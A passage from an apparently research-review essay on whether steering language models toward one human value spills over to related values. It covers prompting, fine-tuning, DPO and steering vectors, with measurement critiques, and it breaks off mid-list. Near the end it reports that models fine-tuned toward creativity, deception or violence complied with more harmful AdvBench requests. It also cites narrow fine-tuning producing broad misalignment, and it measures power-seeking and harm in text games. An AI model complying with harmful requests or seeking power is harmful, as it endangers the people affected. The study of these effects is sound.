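Shuffling doesn't help if the measurement errors themselves follow the circle, and language models that judge text seem to make such errors. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. The models' first choice was right 68% of the time.

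When the models were wrong, they chose a neighbor of the correct value 50.9% of the time. To see how much of this was due to models overusing certain labels, Chetvergov and colleagues reshuffled each model's wrong answers, keeping fixed the number of errors for each correct value and the number of times the model used each wrong label. Neighbors made up 24.4% of the errors after reshuffling. Opposing values made up 6.4% of the actual errors, compared with 10.8% after reshuffling.

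These errors would make spillover appear where there is none. Suppose steering makes a model produce 100 more texts about universalism and changes nothing else. At the average error rates in the study, a judge would label about 48 of them as universalism and 30 as benevolence, so benevolence would seem to rise more than half as much as universalism. Comparing the model before and after steering doesn't remove this error, because the steered model produces more of the texts that the judge mislabels.

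The false spillover would also be lopsided. Only 2.9% of benevolence texts were labeled as universalism, so steering toward benevolence would seem to have little effect on universalism. The models also labeled security texts as power about four times as often as expected from the reshuffled answers, which could distort a test of whether those two neighboring values rise together.

Some of these errors may reflect real overlap between the values. Two people labeled each text, and they chose the same value only 62% of the time. But the models made the same main errors on the 611 texts where both people agreed with the reference label. The study also forced models to choose a single value from a list of names without definitions, and judges that rate each value separately might do better.

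Judges also differ a lot in their errors. One model labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model labeled 86% of all texts correctly. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families, so it is better to test the judge itself on texts with known values, calculate how much false spillover its errors would produce, and check whether the observed spillover is larger than that.

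### Limited scales, damaged models and shared wording

Ratings that start near the end of the scale can move far in only one direction. If a model already rates benevolence at 5.8 out of 6, steering toward universalism can raise it by at most 0.2, even if the two values are closely linked. Power often starts near the bottom, so it has little room to fall.

This becomes more serious when steering damages the model. A model that answered at random would give every value an average rating of 3.5. If it had previously rated benevolence at 5.5 and power at 2, benevolence would fall by 2 points and power would rise by 1.5, which would look like successful steering toward power with the expected drop in an opposing value. Applying a random vector of the same strength would reveal the problem. Steering toward benevolence would also reveal it, since a damaged model would still rate benevolence lower.

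Shared wording can also produce spillover between neighbors. If the prompt for power and the questionnaire items for security both mention control or protection, the model may be responding to the shared words. Rozen and colleagues used a separate questionnaire for their anchors, which reduces this risk, but Schwartz helped write both questionnaires, so some similar phrasing is likely.

Steering vectors have a related problem, because a single argument often expresses several values. If the same kinds of arguments are used as examples of both power and achievement, the two vectors will be similar for that reason alone. Abootorabi and colleagues tested for this by rebuilding their vectors from paraphrased examples, and again from a set that favored arguments with only one value. About half of the examples in the second set had a single label, so using that set reduces the overlap but doesn't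 eliminate it.

### The minimum for a convincing test

A convincing test of circular spillover would need at least the following:

- The researcher steers toward every value on the list and fixes the order and spacing of the circle in advance.
- A control push of similar strength, such as a random vector or an unrelated prompt, shows how much the values move when the model is merely disturbed.
- The results include the original change in every value, along with centered scores and any matrix with its averages removed.
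- The true order beats thousands of shuffled orders, as well as wrong orders that keep related values together and a prediction based on co-occurrence in text.
- Neighbors from different groups, such as power and security, rise together too. Otherwise four separate blocks would explain the results just as well.
- The measurement uses different wording from the steering, and at least one measure either needs no judge or uses a judge whose confusions are known and too small to explain the effect.

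## Prompting a model to hold one value

Much of the evidence for circular spillover in language models comes from prompting, the easiest way to steer. It starts with value anchoring, which Rozen and colleagues originally developed to study whether a model's answers in one conversation could pass for those of a single person, and whether many conversations together could resemble a population.

They tested six models and had each one answer the 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four also told the model whom to answer as:

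- a person who holds one value, described with a phrase such as "being ambitious and successful" (value anchoring)
- a person with a randomly chosen age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character the model had invented earlier in two or three sentences
- a title and surname, such as Ms. followed by a name common in one of five ethnic groups

Every experiment used two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. At temperature 0 a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at 0.7 its answers vary more. The table shows the misfit between each model's map of the 19 values and the human map, so lower numbers mean a closer match. Each cell lists the result for temperature 0 first, then 0.7.

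| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographics | Character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
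| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

The misfit was 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchoring, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain prompt. Anchoring had the lowest misfit, or tied for the lowest, in 11 of the 12 rows of results. The exception was Gemma 2 27B at the higher temperature, where prompts with demographics did slightly better. Prompts with names came within 0.01 of anchoring on Gemma 2 9B, and prompts with invented characters matched it on GPT-4. The table has no margins of error, so I would not draw conclusions from gaps this small.

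The average curve around the anchored value is more direct evidence. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. A sine wave fitted the curves well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

That exception is odd, because Gemma 2 9B has one of the best maps. But a map depends only on which values rise and fall together, while the curve also depends on each anchor raising the right values. If some anchors raised values several steps away from the intended one, a model's map could still be circular while its curve was flat or off-center. Rozen and colleagues don't explain the exception.

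### How much the setup explains

The plain prompt was bound to do badly because, at temperature 0, the 300 runs differed only in whether the questionnaire described men or women, which left hardly any variation to correlate. Some models also answered items about the same value inconsistently. Names, demographics and invented characters are a fairer comparison because they also vary between conversations.

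Even so, value anchoring has an advantage over them. Unlike a human population, the anchored conversations are spread evenly over all the values, so most of the differences between conversations come from the anchors. The resulting circle is therefore weak evidence that a model without anchors would produce a varied set of coherent personalities.

This matters less for spillover, because the effect of the anchors is what we want to know. The even spread also can't produce a circle by itself. The circle appears only because each anchor moves other values as well as its own. If each anchor raised only its own value, every pair of values would have the same slightly negative correlation, and the map would have no particular order.

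In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether the even spread affects the fit. Naama Rozen also led the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent. They prompted seven models with lines such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a description of the value. Each model answered the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire 100 times for each of the ten values, and the researchers then mixed the answers in different proportions.

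With equal shares, the average match to the human map was 79.4 out of 100. Another mix was based on survey research in which 53% of people had no single dominant value. It used the unprompted model's answers for those people and set each value's share to the proportion of people for whom it dominates. The match rose to 82.8, so the proportions make a small difference.

The paper calls these scores correlations but defines them as one minus the misfit, so the seven models' equal-share scores of 73.6 to 84.4 correspond to misfits of about 0.16 to 0.26. Rozen and colleagues found similar misfits, though with ten values instead of 19. Larger models did not consistently do better. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it doesn't show how today's strongest models respond.

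Another possible explanation is that the model answers all the items at once, so it can make later ratings consistent with earlier ones. Rozen and colleagues checked this on the two Llama models by presenting the items one at a time. With value anchoring, the smaller model's misfit stayed at 0.18 at temperature 0 and rose from 0.16 to 0.18 at temperature 0.7. The larger model's misfit rose from 0.10 to 0.14 at both temperatures.

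Anchoring still had the lowest misfit of the four prompts compared. On the larger model, though, its lead over invented characters shrank a lot, because the misfit for characters fell from about 0.4 to 0.20. Answering everything at once seems to help a little with anchoring, but it clearly isn't the source of the circle.

The wording of the prompts is harder to rule out as an explanation. For example, Yehudai and colleagues' descriptions of universalism and benevolence both mention people's welfare, so some of the similarity between these neighboring values is already in the prompts. Rozen and colleagues used shorter anchors, which lessens this problem.

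The list of anchors seems to have two phrases swapped. The phrase for "power: dominance" is about money and possessions, while the one for "power: resources" is about getting others to do what you want. These values are neighbors, so the swap would hardly change the average curve, but it would matter to anyone who reused the list to study power.

### GPT-4o in everyday situations

Schwartz's questionnaires describe people by their general goals, and a model's training data may include a lot about how such goals relate. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used more concrete material in *Value Portrait*. They collected 104 questions from chats with AI models, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each.

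Then 681 people rated how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each response. They also filled in a questionnaire about their values. A response became an item for power if people's ratings of it had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much they cared about power.

A model takes the test by rating the responses in the same way. Its score for power is its average rating of the power items, centered as in the questionnaires. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to judge which value a response expresses.

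Han and colleagues steered GPT-4o by writing in its instructions that it held one of the ten values, with a definition of that value. Steering toward power raised power by 0.55 and achievement by 0.49, and lowered universalism by 1.10. The table gives the effects in both directions for the 11 pairs of values they discuss.

| Values | Expected relation | Effect of steering the first on the second | Effect of steering the second on the first |
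|---|---|---|---|
| Power, achievement | Rise together | +0.49 | +0.18 |
| Hedonism, stimulation | Rise together | +0.24 | +0.67 |
| Stimulation, self-direction | Rise together | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Conformity, security | Rise together | +0.45 | +0.54 |
| Conformity, tradition | Rise together | +0.06 | +0.75 |
| Security, tradition | Rise together | +0.17 | +0.57 |
| Power, universalism | Conflict | −1.10 | −0.41 |
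| Benevolence, achievement | Conflict | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Hedonism, tradition | Conflict | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| Hedonism, conformity | Conflict | −0.46 | −0.33 |
| Security, stimulation | Conflict | −0.67 | −0.23 |

All 22 changes go in the expected direction, but they cover only 11 of the 45 pairs that the ten values form. Han and colleagues measured all 45. They report the other 34 in a table but mostly don't discuss them, and those 34 include every serious misfit.

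For six of the ten target values, another value rose more than the target did. Steering toward security raised security by 0.56 but raised self-direction, its opposite on the circle, by 0.84. Steering toward benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 and security by 1.08. Steering toward tradition lowered benevolence, its neighbor, by 0.75.

Averaging the whole table by distance gives a fairer picture than either set of examples:

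| Distance from the target | Average change |
|---|---|
| 1 step (adjacent) | +0.22 |
| 2 steps | +0.07 |
| 3 steps | −0.02 |
| 4 steps | −0.23 |
| 5 steps (opposing) | −0.18 |

This is roughly the decline that the theory predicts. It would continue to the last step without the pair of self-direction and security, since the other four opposing pairs average −0.38. But individual changes vary widely around these averages. Across all 90 changes in non-target values, the correlation with the cosine prediction is only about 0.40, so predictions from the circle about a single value would often be wrong.

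Some of the irregularity comes from giving GPT-4o a profile of any kind. Han and colleagues also gave it 25 demographic profiles, which state attributes such as gender, age group or religion. All 25 lowered benevolence and raised security, by averages of 0.45 and 0.33 respectively. Universalism fell under 24 of them, with an average change of −0.34.

These profiles serve as a control, and they change how some of the results should be interpreted. Han and colleagues conclude from the weak effect of the benevolence prompt that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. A simpler explanation is that adding any profile lowers the benevolence score, which offsets part of the prompt's effect. Compared with the average demographic profile, the benevolence prompt raised the score by about 0.56.

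The same comparison shrinks the effect of power on universalism from −1.10 to about −0.76, which is still large. It barely changes the effect of security on self-direction, because the demographic profiles hardly moved self-direction. It also can't explain the decline with distance, because an effect that is the same for every target shifts all the averages equally.

The items may account for part of the decline. One response can count toward several values, and Han and colleagues found 154 cases in which a response was linked to two values in the same direction. The two values were adjacent in 62% of these cases. If a response counts toward both power and achievement, a higher rating for it raises both scores. Han and colleagues reasonably see this overlap as a reflection of how values work in real life, but it also makes adjacent values more likely to rise together even when a model has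 changed its ratings of only a few responses.

Their first attempt at writing the items also shows that a value prompt can control a model's writing only loosely. They told GPT-4o to respond as a person deeply guided by one value, then tested 80 of the resulting texts on people. Of these, 47 correlated with some value, but only nine appealed to people who held the intended one. When GPT-4o was asked what a lonely person could do from the standpoint of power, it advised connecting with "influential circles" to gain social standing. This seemed forced to the researchers, who suggest that GPT-4o overemphasizes whatever the prompt spells out.

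The scores are centered, so the fall of 1.10 in universalism is only relative. The study also covers steering in only one model. Its results support circular spillover as a tendency, but they are much messier than the curves from questionnaires.

### Effects on reported behavior

Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether a value prompt changes more than a model's value ratings. Under each of the ten value prompts, they asked each model whether it agreed with statements about personality, politics, religion and ethics, with 50 statements for each topic. They then combined the results into the four higher-order groups.

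The pattern of agreement under conservation prompts correlated negatively with the pattern under openness prompts, as did the patterns for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement also made the models agree more with politically conservative statements than the other prompts did, which fits research on people. These results support the two main oppositions in the circle but don't test the order of the values within each group.

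They then gave the models five questionnaires about behavior and personality. For each model, they calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behavior and compared the resulting table with one from human studies. A score of 1 would mean the two tables have the same pattern.

| Questionnaire | What the respondent reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them to a partner and a cause | 0.78 |
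| Everyday behavior | How often they do things that express each value | 0.73 |
| Big Five | Personality traits | 0.64 |
| Donation causes | How likely they are to give to nine kinds of cause | 0.45 |
| Prosocialness | How often they help, share and care for others | 0.39 |

These scores depend partly on spillover, because people who hold a value strongly tend to do less of what conflicts with it. To match the human table, a model prompted to value power has to report less helping as well as more interest in status.

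The scores for the charity game and for prosocialness deserve less weight than the one for everyday behavior. The human figures for the charity game come from 46 business students. The prosocialness questionnaire yields a single score, so it gives only about ten correlations, one per value. Llama 3 8B scored −0.04 for prosocialness, while every other model scored at least 0.36.

The everyday questionnaire covers 85 behaviors, and its human data come from 1,857 people in four countries. But respondents report how often they did each behavior in the past year, and a model can only answer that in character. The results therefore show that the models can match behaviors to values, but not that a model prompted toward power would act differently when given a real task.

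Yehudai and colleagues also tested replacing the description of the value with a value questionnaire that a prompted model had already filled in. The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Llama 3 70B and both of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models stayed within 0.04 of their earlier scores, while Qwen3 fell from 0.56 to 0.17. At least some models can therefore work out the right behavior from a set of ratings, which makes it less likely that they were only picking up on words in the value descriptions.

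### Prompts that only name the value

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, concluded instead that models can't be steered to Schwartz's values. They took single items from the 21-item questionnaire and added an instruction to answer according to a named value, such as self-direction. The model then chose between "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me".

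For each item, they compared the influence of the relevant value with that of all the others. An item scored 11 if the relevant value had the most influence and 0 if it had the least. They expected scores near 11, but unrelated values usually had more influence than the relevant one, and no model did much better than chance in any language they tested. The models included GPT-4o, which Han and colleagues later steered with some success.

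Differences in the prompts explain part of the disagreement. Moore and colleagues gave the model only a value's name, and a word like "universalism" or "stimulation" conveys little of what Schwartz meant by it. When Yehudai and colleagues repeated their test of agreement using names alone, the expected oppositions between groups of values were less consistent than with descriptions.

I think how they measured influence matters more. They calculated how much more probable the value had made the answer the model chose after seeing it. This measure ignores whether the answer was "like me" or "not like me".

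Suppose a model already gives "like me" a probability of 0.9 for an item about having new ideas. Adding "self-direction" can raise this only slightly, say to 0.98, which is an influence of 0.08. If adding "conformity" raises the probability of "not like me" from 0.1 to 0.7, its influence is 0.6. Conformity then counts as the more influential value, and the item counts against steerability.

But the circle predicts this, because conformity conflicts with self-direction. So a model whose spillover followed the circle perfectly could still score badly on this measure, especially for values it already endorses. The ranks don't identify which unrelated values had the most influence or the direction of their effects, so they are not evidence against circular spillover. They show that naming a value can have large effects on answers to questions about other values. Moore and colleagues caution that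 models may encode values in a way their test didn't capture.

Their test is also noisier because they took one answer to each two-option item, while Rozen and colleagues averaged three ratings on a six-step scale for each value and then averaged over many conversations.

Naming a value in a prompt can be enough to change what a model writes. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 short dialogues, once for each of Schwartz's ten values. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other asked for a response that aligned with a named value. A classifier checked the responses for the target value.

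The average score rose from 0.57 with the neutral prompt to 0.83 when the prompt named the value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-direction gained the most, going from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54. The classifier was far from perfect and was less accurate for self-direction than for most other values.

This result doesn't show whether naming a value steers the model selectively. Abbo and Belpaeme scored each response only for the target value, so a prompt that raised all ten values equally would have scored just as well. They leave the effect on the other values to future work, although someone could measure it by running the classifier for all ten values on the existing responses.

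A test for spillover from prompting a model to hold one value should not give a response credit just for mentioning a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which compares prompted values with those a model expresses by default, tells its judge to count a value only if it shows in intent, actions or attitudes. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a similar rule and has the judge rate every response on all 19 values. It compares those ratings with a user's whole profile, but the same rating procedure could also be used for a model prompted toward a single value.

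## Fine-tuning a model on one value

A value prompt describes the kind of person the model should answer as, and the model can infer that person's other traits from what it has learned about similar people. Fine-tuning usually provides only examples of the desired output, and the resulting parameter changes apply to every later conversation.

A model can change in many different ways that all fit the same fine-tuning examples. Suppose a developer trains a model to give low ratings to statements about wealth and influence. The model could learn a narrow habit, such as answering "1" whenever a survey question mentions money. It could also learn to answer like someone who doesn't care about status, which would affect its answers about other values too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of broad change from Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on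 a narrow task led to misaligned behavior in unrelated areas.

Early work on training values into models targeted mixes of values rather than single values. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang et al., 2023) introduced "value injection", which fine-tunes a model to write arguments and answer questions in line with a chosen mix of Schwartz values, in order to predict the opinions of people with that mix. Because this training sets a target for every value, it can't show spillover from one value to the others. Later studies that train models on whole value profiles and then test them for harmful behavior have the same limitation.

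### Lowering one value at a time

Nie and colleagues trained on single values. They used a language model to write first-person statements about everyday habits and decisions, ten for each specific item in the 20-value list, which gave 594 different statements. They turned these into about 16,000 survey questions by varying the wording around them. Each question asks how much a statement motivates the model's actions, and the answer is a single digit from 1 to 6.

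The training data used 1 as the answer for the target value and kept the model's own earlier answers for everything else. A control model was trained on its own earlier answers, unchanged, to separate the effect of lowering a value from the effect of practicing the survey.

*Survey-to-Behavior*, an early version of the study, has one trained model for each of the 20 values. The later version merges these values into Schwartz's original ten. The table shows its results on statements not in the training data. In each cell, the first number is the drop in the target value, and the second is the average change in the ratings for all other values.

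| Value lowered | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.86 / 0.05 | 1.57 / 0.48 | 1.50 / 0.34 |
| Achievement | 2.60 / 0.11 | 3.30 / 0.54 | 3.02 / 0.32 |
| Hedonism | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.24 |
| Stimulation | 3.25 / 0.07 | 2.21 / 0.51 | 3.27 / 0.30 |
| Self-direction | 2.96 / 0.28 | 2.37 / 0.44 | 1.84 / 0.30 |
| Universalism | 3.32 / 0.19 | 2.66 / 0.51 | 3.22 / 0.27 |
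| Benevolence | 3.53 / 0.27 | 3.57 / 0.75 | 2.58 / 0.34 |
| Tradition | 1.68 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.61 | 2.13 / 0.24 |
| Conformity | 3.13 / 0.41 | 1.88 / 0.40 | 2.32 / 0.38 |
| Security | 2.99 / 0.31 | 3.07 / 0.89 | 2.76 / 0.33 |
| Average | 2.56 / 0.18 | 2.39 / 0.56 | 2.26 / 0.31 |

The second number doesn't show the direction of the changes. If lowering power raised universalism by 0.3, as the circle predicts, it would add the same amount to the average as if it lowered universalism by 0.3. Nie and colleagues don't report the changes for each non-target value, so readers can't compare the results with the circle value by value. The differences between rows don't test the circle either, because if the values are equally spaced, it predicts the same average change for every target of equal strength.

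Going by the table, the other values changed on average by 7% as much as the target in Qwen3, 14% in Falcon3 and 23% in Llama. If they had followed the cosine curve, with a peak as large as the drop in the target, the average would have been about 61%.

Even these figures probably overstate the spillover. Training Falcon3 against hedonism did not change its ratings for new statements about hedonism, yet its ratings for the other values changed by 0.24 on average. Falcon3's average across all targets was 0.31, so much of that change seems to come from noise or from the training in general.

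Most of the training examples explicitly taught the models to leave the other values unchanged. The results show that such examples can help a developer change one value while keeping spillover in survey answers small, but they don't show how much spillover would occur without the examples.

### A hint that related values are hard to separate

Comparing the two versions of the study gives some indirect evidence about closely related values. In the 20-value version, training against one part of universalism, such as concern for equality, meant holding constant its other parts, including protection of nature. In Qwen3, the four parts fell by an average of 2.1 points when each was targeted, while universalism fell by 3.3 when targeted as a whole.

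In all three models, benevolence and conformity also fell further as whole values than their parts did on average. This is expected if lowering one part tends to lower the others, because the training then has to work against that tendency. Power does not show this pattern.

Other explanations are possible. A whole value has more statements than any of its parts, so the model sees more examples with a lowered rating. The training also seems to have changed between versions. Hedonism is a single value in both lists, but it fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points in the earlier version and by no more than 0.6 in the later one. A cleaner test would be to train the model against one part of a value, with no examples about the other parts, and then measure the other parts.

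### From ratings to moral judgments

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the lower ratings carried over to the Reddit quarrels described in the first section. For each of the 2,902 posts, GPT-4o had identified a central value and predicted the verdicts of people who care a lot or a little about it. The researchers measured how much of the model's probability moved toward the verdict of someone who cares little. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two steering vectors, one added to the output of a layer's attention component and the other to the output of the whole layer.

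| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +18.3 | +10.5 | +5.0 |
| DPO | +0.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Steering vector, attention output | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Steering vector, whole layer | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The numbers are percentage points, averaged over all posts. Only supervised fine-tuning had a sizable effect in all three models. It also did little damage to their general abilities, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by about 1 to 2 points.

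DPO did poorly even though its training pairs contained more information than a single digit. Each pair contained a statement affirming a value and one opposing it, and for the target value the researchers marked the opposing statement as better. As with the steering vectors, this could push a model toward values on the other side of the circle, since an argument against ambition may well be an argument for helping others. But Nie and colleagues don't report how DPO affected values other than the target.

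The effect of supervised training also varied a lot between values. Training against security moved Qwen3's verdicts on security posts by 61 points. Training against conformity moved all three models' verdicts 2 to 4 points in the wrong direction, although the models' conformity ratings had fallen by 1.9 to 3.1.

The earlier version of the study suggests a reason, at least for the part of conformity that concerns relationships. The training statements were mostly about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the posts were about setting boundaries and keeping the peace in difficult relationships, so low ratings for good manners need not change how a model judges a family dispute.

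Ratings can therefore drop without the expected change in judgment, so a test of spillover should measure both. Nie and colleagues tested each model only on posts about its own target value. They could measure spillover in judgments without further training by running all ten models on all the posts. According to the circle, for example, a model trained against power should judge posts about universalism more like someone who cares a lot about that value.

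Training also worked much better for lowering values than for raising them. Training to raise the target value moved verdicts in the intended direction by only 0.6 to 3.6 points on average. This may be because the models already rated some values highly. Llama's benevolence ratings fell by 3.57 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so they started at about 4.6 or higher, which left little room for an increase.

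### Behavior in text games

The last test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that track how often a player seeks power, breaks moral rules or harms other characters. Here, Nie and colleagues changed several values at once. In one profile, they set both parts of power to 1, moderately lowered achievement, and gave high ratings to universal concern and dependability.

With this profile, Qwen3's power-seeking fell by 20% and its harm to others by 47%, while its moral violations stayed the same. Llama and Falcon3 did not improve on power-seeking or harm, but they started with much lower levels of both than Qwen3.

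The results suggest that training on numerical survey answers can affect a long series of decisions, at least in one model. They don't show spillover, because the training profile targeted values on both sides of the value circle. Qwen3 may have done less harm because it gave less weight to power, more weight to others' welfare, or both.

### Missing results for the other values

Zhang and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on all ten Schwartz values, using Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the target value more than DPO in 19 of the 20 comparisons. This fits the results from the Reddit posts. The Value Alignment Tax study compares the two methods as well.

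Zhang and colleagues conclude that a developer can move one value precisely without distorting the rest of a model's profile. They base this on charts for four target values, each showing the other nine values staying close to where they started. However, in the text, they describe these runs as prompting, not fine-tuning, and give no figures for the other values. Their fine-tuning results cover only the target values.

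Their measure would also make circular spillover hard to see. They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and had five language models label each question with the Schwartz values it reflects. All five labeled a question about the importance of friends with both stimulation and conformity, which are exact opposites on the ten-value circle. An answer to that question that raises one score therefore raises the other, whatever the model's priorities.

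### Training on everyday values

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results on what else changes when a model is fine-tuned on one value. Arora and colleagues argue that Schwartz's values are hard to express in a chatbot's replies, so they chose 15 everyday values instead, including empathy, creativity, honesty, fairness, privacy and humor, as well as deception and violence.

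The researchers built their training data from four existing collections of preference pairs, in which a person or a model had marked one of two responses as better. A language model listed the values in each response. For each target value, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it. If that response had been marked as worse, they switched the labels, so the training always favored the response with the target value. The resulting sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

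The labels were reasonably good overall. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of a sample of responses, but in only 54% of the curiosity responses and 38% of the empathy responses. Arora and colleagues think people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot.

Fine-tuning on one value with DPO can cause spillover even if the values are not otherwise linked. DPO trains the model to prefer one whole response over another, so it reinforces any trait that tends to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. If creative responses in the data are also longer, more cheerful or more concerned with innovation, the model will learn those traits too.

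Arora and colleagues used DPO to train eight models, three base and five instruction-tuned. They then gave the models 6,360 requests about 212 political issues, such as to write an essay or a bad rap. They compared training alone, a system prompt alone that told the model to express the value, and both together. The table gives the percentage of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values, with the range across models.

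| Models | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4–1.9 | 1.2–1.9 | 5.4–10.5 | 18.7–27.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.7–3.0 | 16.2–53.8 | 3.9–4.5 | 21.5–56.4 |

For instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the effect came from the prompt. Fine-tuning alone raised scores by less than 2 points, and combining it with the prompt raised them 3 to 6 points more than the prompt alone. The prompt had no effect on base models until they were fine-tuned, which probably taught them to follow instructions as well as to express the value.

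The exact percentages are uncertain. With both methods together, the results average about 33% across models but about 21% across values, though both averages should cover the same responses.

### Which values came along

For each target value, Arora and colleagues list the five most common values in the responses produced with both the prompt and training. The table shows the two most common values other than the target.

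| Target value | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Empathy, innovation | Innovation, inclusivity |
| Justice | Fairness, equality | Fairness, accountability |
| Honesty | Respect, transparency | Respect, transparency |
| Empathy | Understanding, support | Understanding, inclusivity |
| Deception | Accuracy, compliance | Transparency, accountability |
| Violence | Compliance, empathy | Respect, understanding |

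The lists rank values by how common they were, not by how much they increased, and some values are common whatever the target. In the instruction-tuned models, respect is in the top five for 12 of the 15 targets and understanding for 11. Both are in the top five even when the target is violence. They may just be values these models usually express when they write about politics.

Values that appear alongside only a few steering targets are better evidence of spillover, because the steering probably did increase them. Innovation appears only in models steered toward creativity or curiosity, and compassion only in those steered toward empathy. Fairness appears only in models steered toward honesty, justice, legality or fairness itself.

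But no theory arranges these 15 values in a circle, so the results can't confirm or contradict circular spillover. No theory predicts which values should become less common either, and a list of the most common values wouldn't show a decrease. Pairs such as justice and fairness are also so close in meaning that the model labeling the responses could easily assign both to the same sentence.

Co-occurrence in the training data could also explain the pattern. Arora and colleagues already have value labels for both responses in every training pair, so they could check this. If innovation appears mostly in the favored responses of the creativity set, DPO would have reinforced it along with creativity. For instruction-tuned models, the prompt is an even more likely cause, because the training added so little.

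### When steering brings out the contrary value

Deception is the clearest case of a model moving away from its target value. It was the most common value in the base models' responses, but it wasn't among the top five in the instruction-tuned models, where transparency and accountability came first and second. Violence was also missing from the top five when it was the target, but the values that did appear were the usual ones, such as respect and understanding.

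Arora and colleagues attribute the deception result to the models' earlier safety training, which is plausible because the base models hadn't had that training. An instruction-tuned model that is told to express deception may write about why deception is wrong, and a labeler would reasonably mark that as transparency. The result is therefore better evidence of how these models respond to instructions that conflict with their safety training than of how deception relates to other values.

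### Effects on refusals and warmth

Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, again using the prompt and training together, and had another model judge whether they complied. Models steered toward empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models. Those steered toward deception or violence refused less often than the originals, and those steered toward creativity refused even less often.

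The creativity result shows that training on a harmless-sounding value can have harmful side effects. The switched labels may be one cause, because they reward responses that the original annotators had rejected, sometimes for being unsafe. But about half of the pairs for both creativity and empathy had switched labels, and empathy increased refusals, so they can't be the whole explanation. The instruction to be creative may also lead a model to treat a harmful request as a writing exercise.

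Averaged across the eight models, fine-tuning on any of the 15 values also made responses more empathetic toward users and more likely to validate their feelings and opinions. This happened even when the target was deception or violence, so the effect seems to come from the prompts or the chat data in general. To attribute a rise in empathy to a particular value, a study would have to compare it with the rise from steering toward unrelated values.

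## How values move together across scenarios

The studies so far mostly report how much each value changed on average, which can hide spillover if the changes cancel out. For example, a model steered toward power might put more weight on achievement in scenarios about work and less in scenarios about family. Its average for achievement could then stay the same, even though the steering changed how it treats achievement in almost every scenario.

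In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) look for such changes by comparing the shifts in two values across many scenarios. Two values *co-move* if their shifts tend to rise and fall together, or if one tends to rise where the other falls. They call the overall amount of co-movement a tax because they see it as a loss of precision, even when the values that also move are good.

Psychologists call the importance of a value in one situation a *value state*. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues measured value states for 13,873 everyday acts by 374 people. Chen and Shen do something similar with a model's ratings of actions in invented scenarios.

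### From ratings to a tax

The method has six steps:

1. The model rates an action in a scenario from 1 to 5. The researchers convert the rating to a score from −1 to 1 and flip the sign if the action goes against the value in question, so a high score always means support for the value.
2. They repeat this after steering and subtract the old score from the new one. This gives a shift for each value in each scenario.
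3. The average shift in the target value is the *gain*. Dividing another value's average shift by the size of the gain gives its shift per unit of gain, which allows comparisons between strong and weak steering.
4. For each pair of values, they calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of shifts. With ten values, this gives a 10 × 10 matrix, R.
5. The tax for one value is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations in its row of R.
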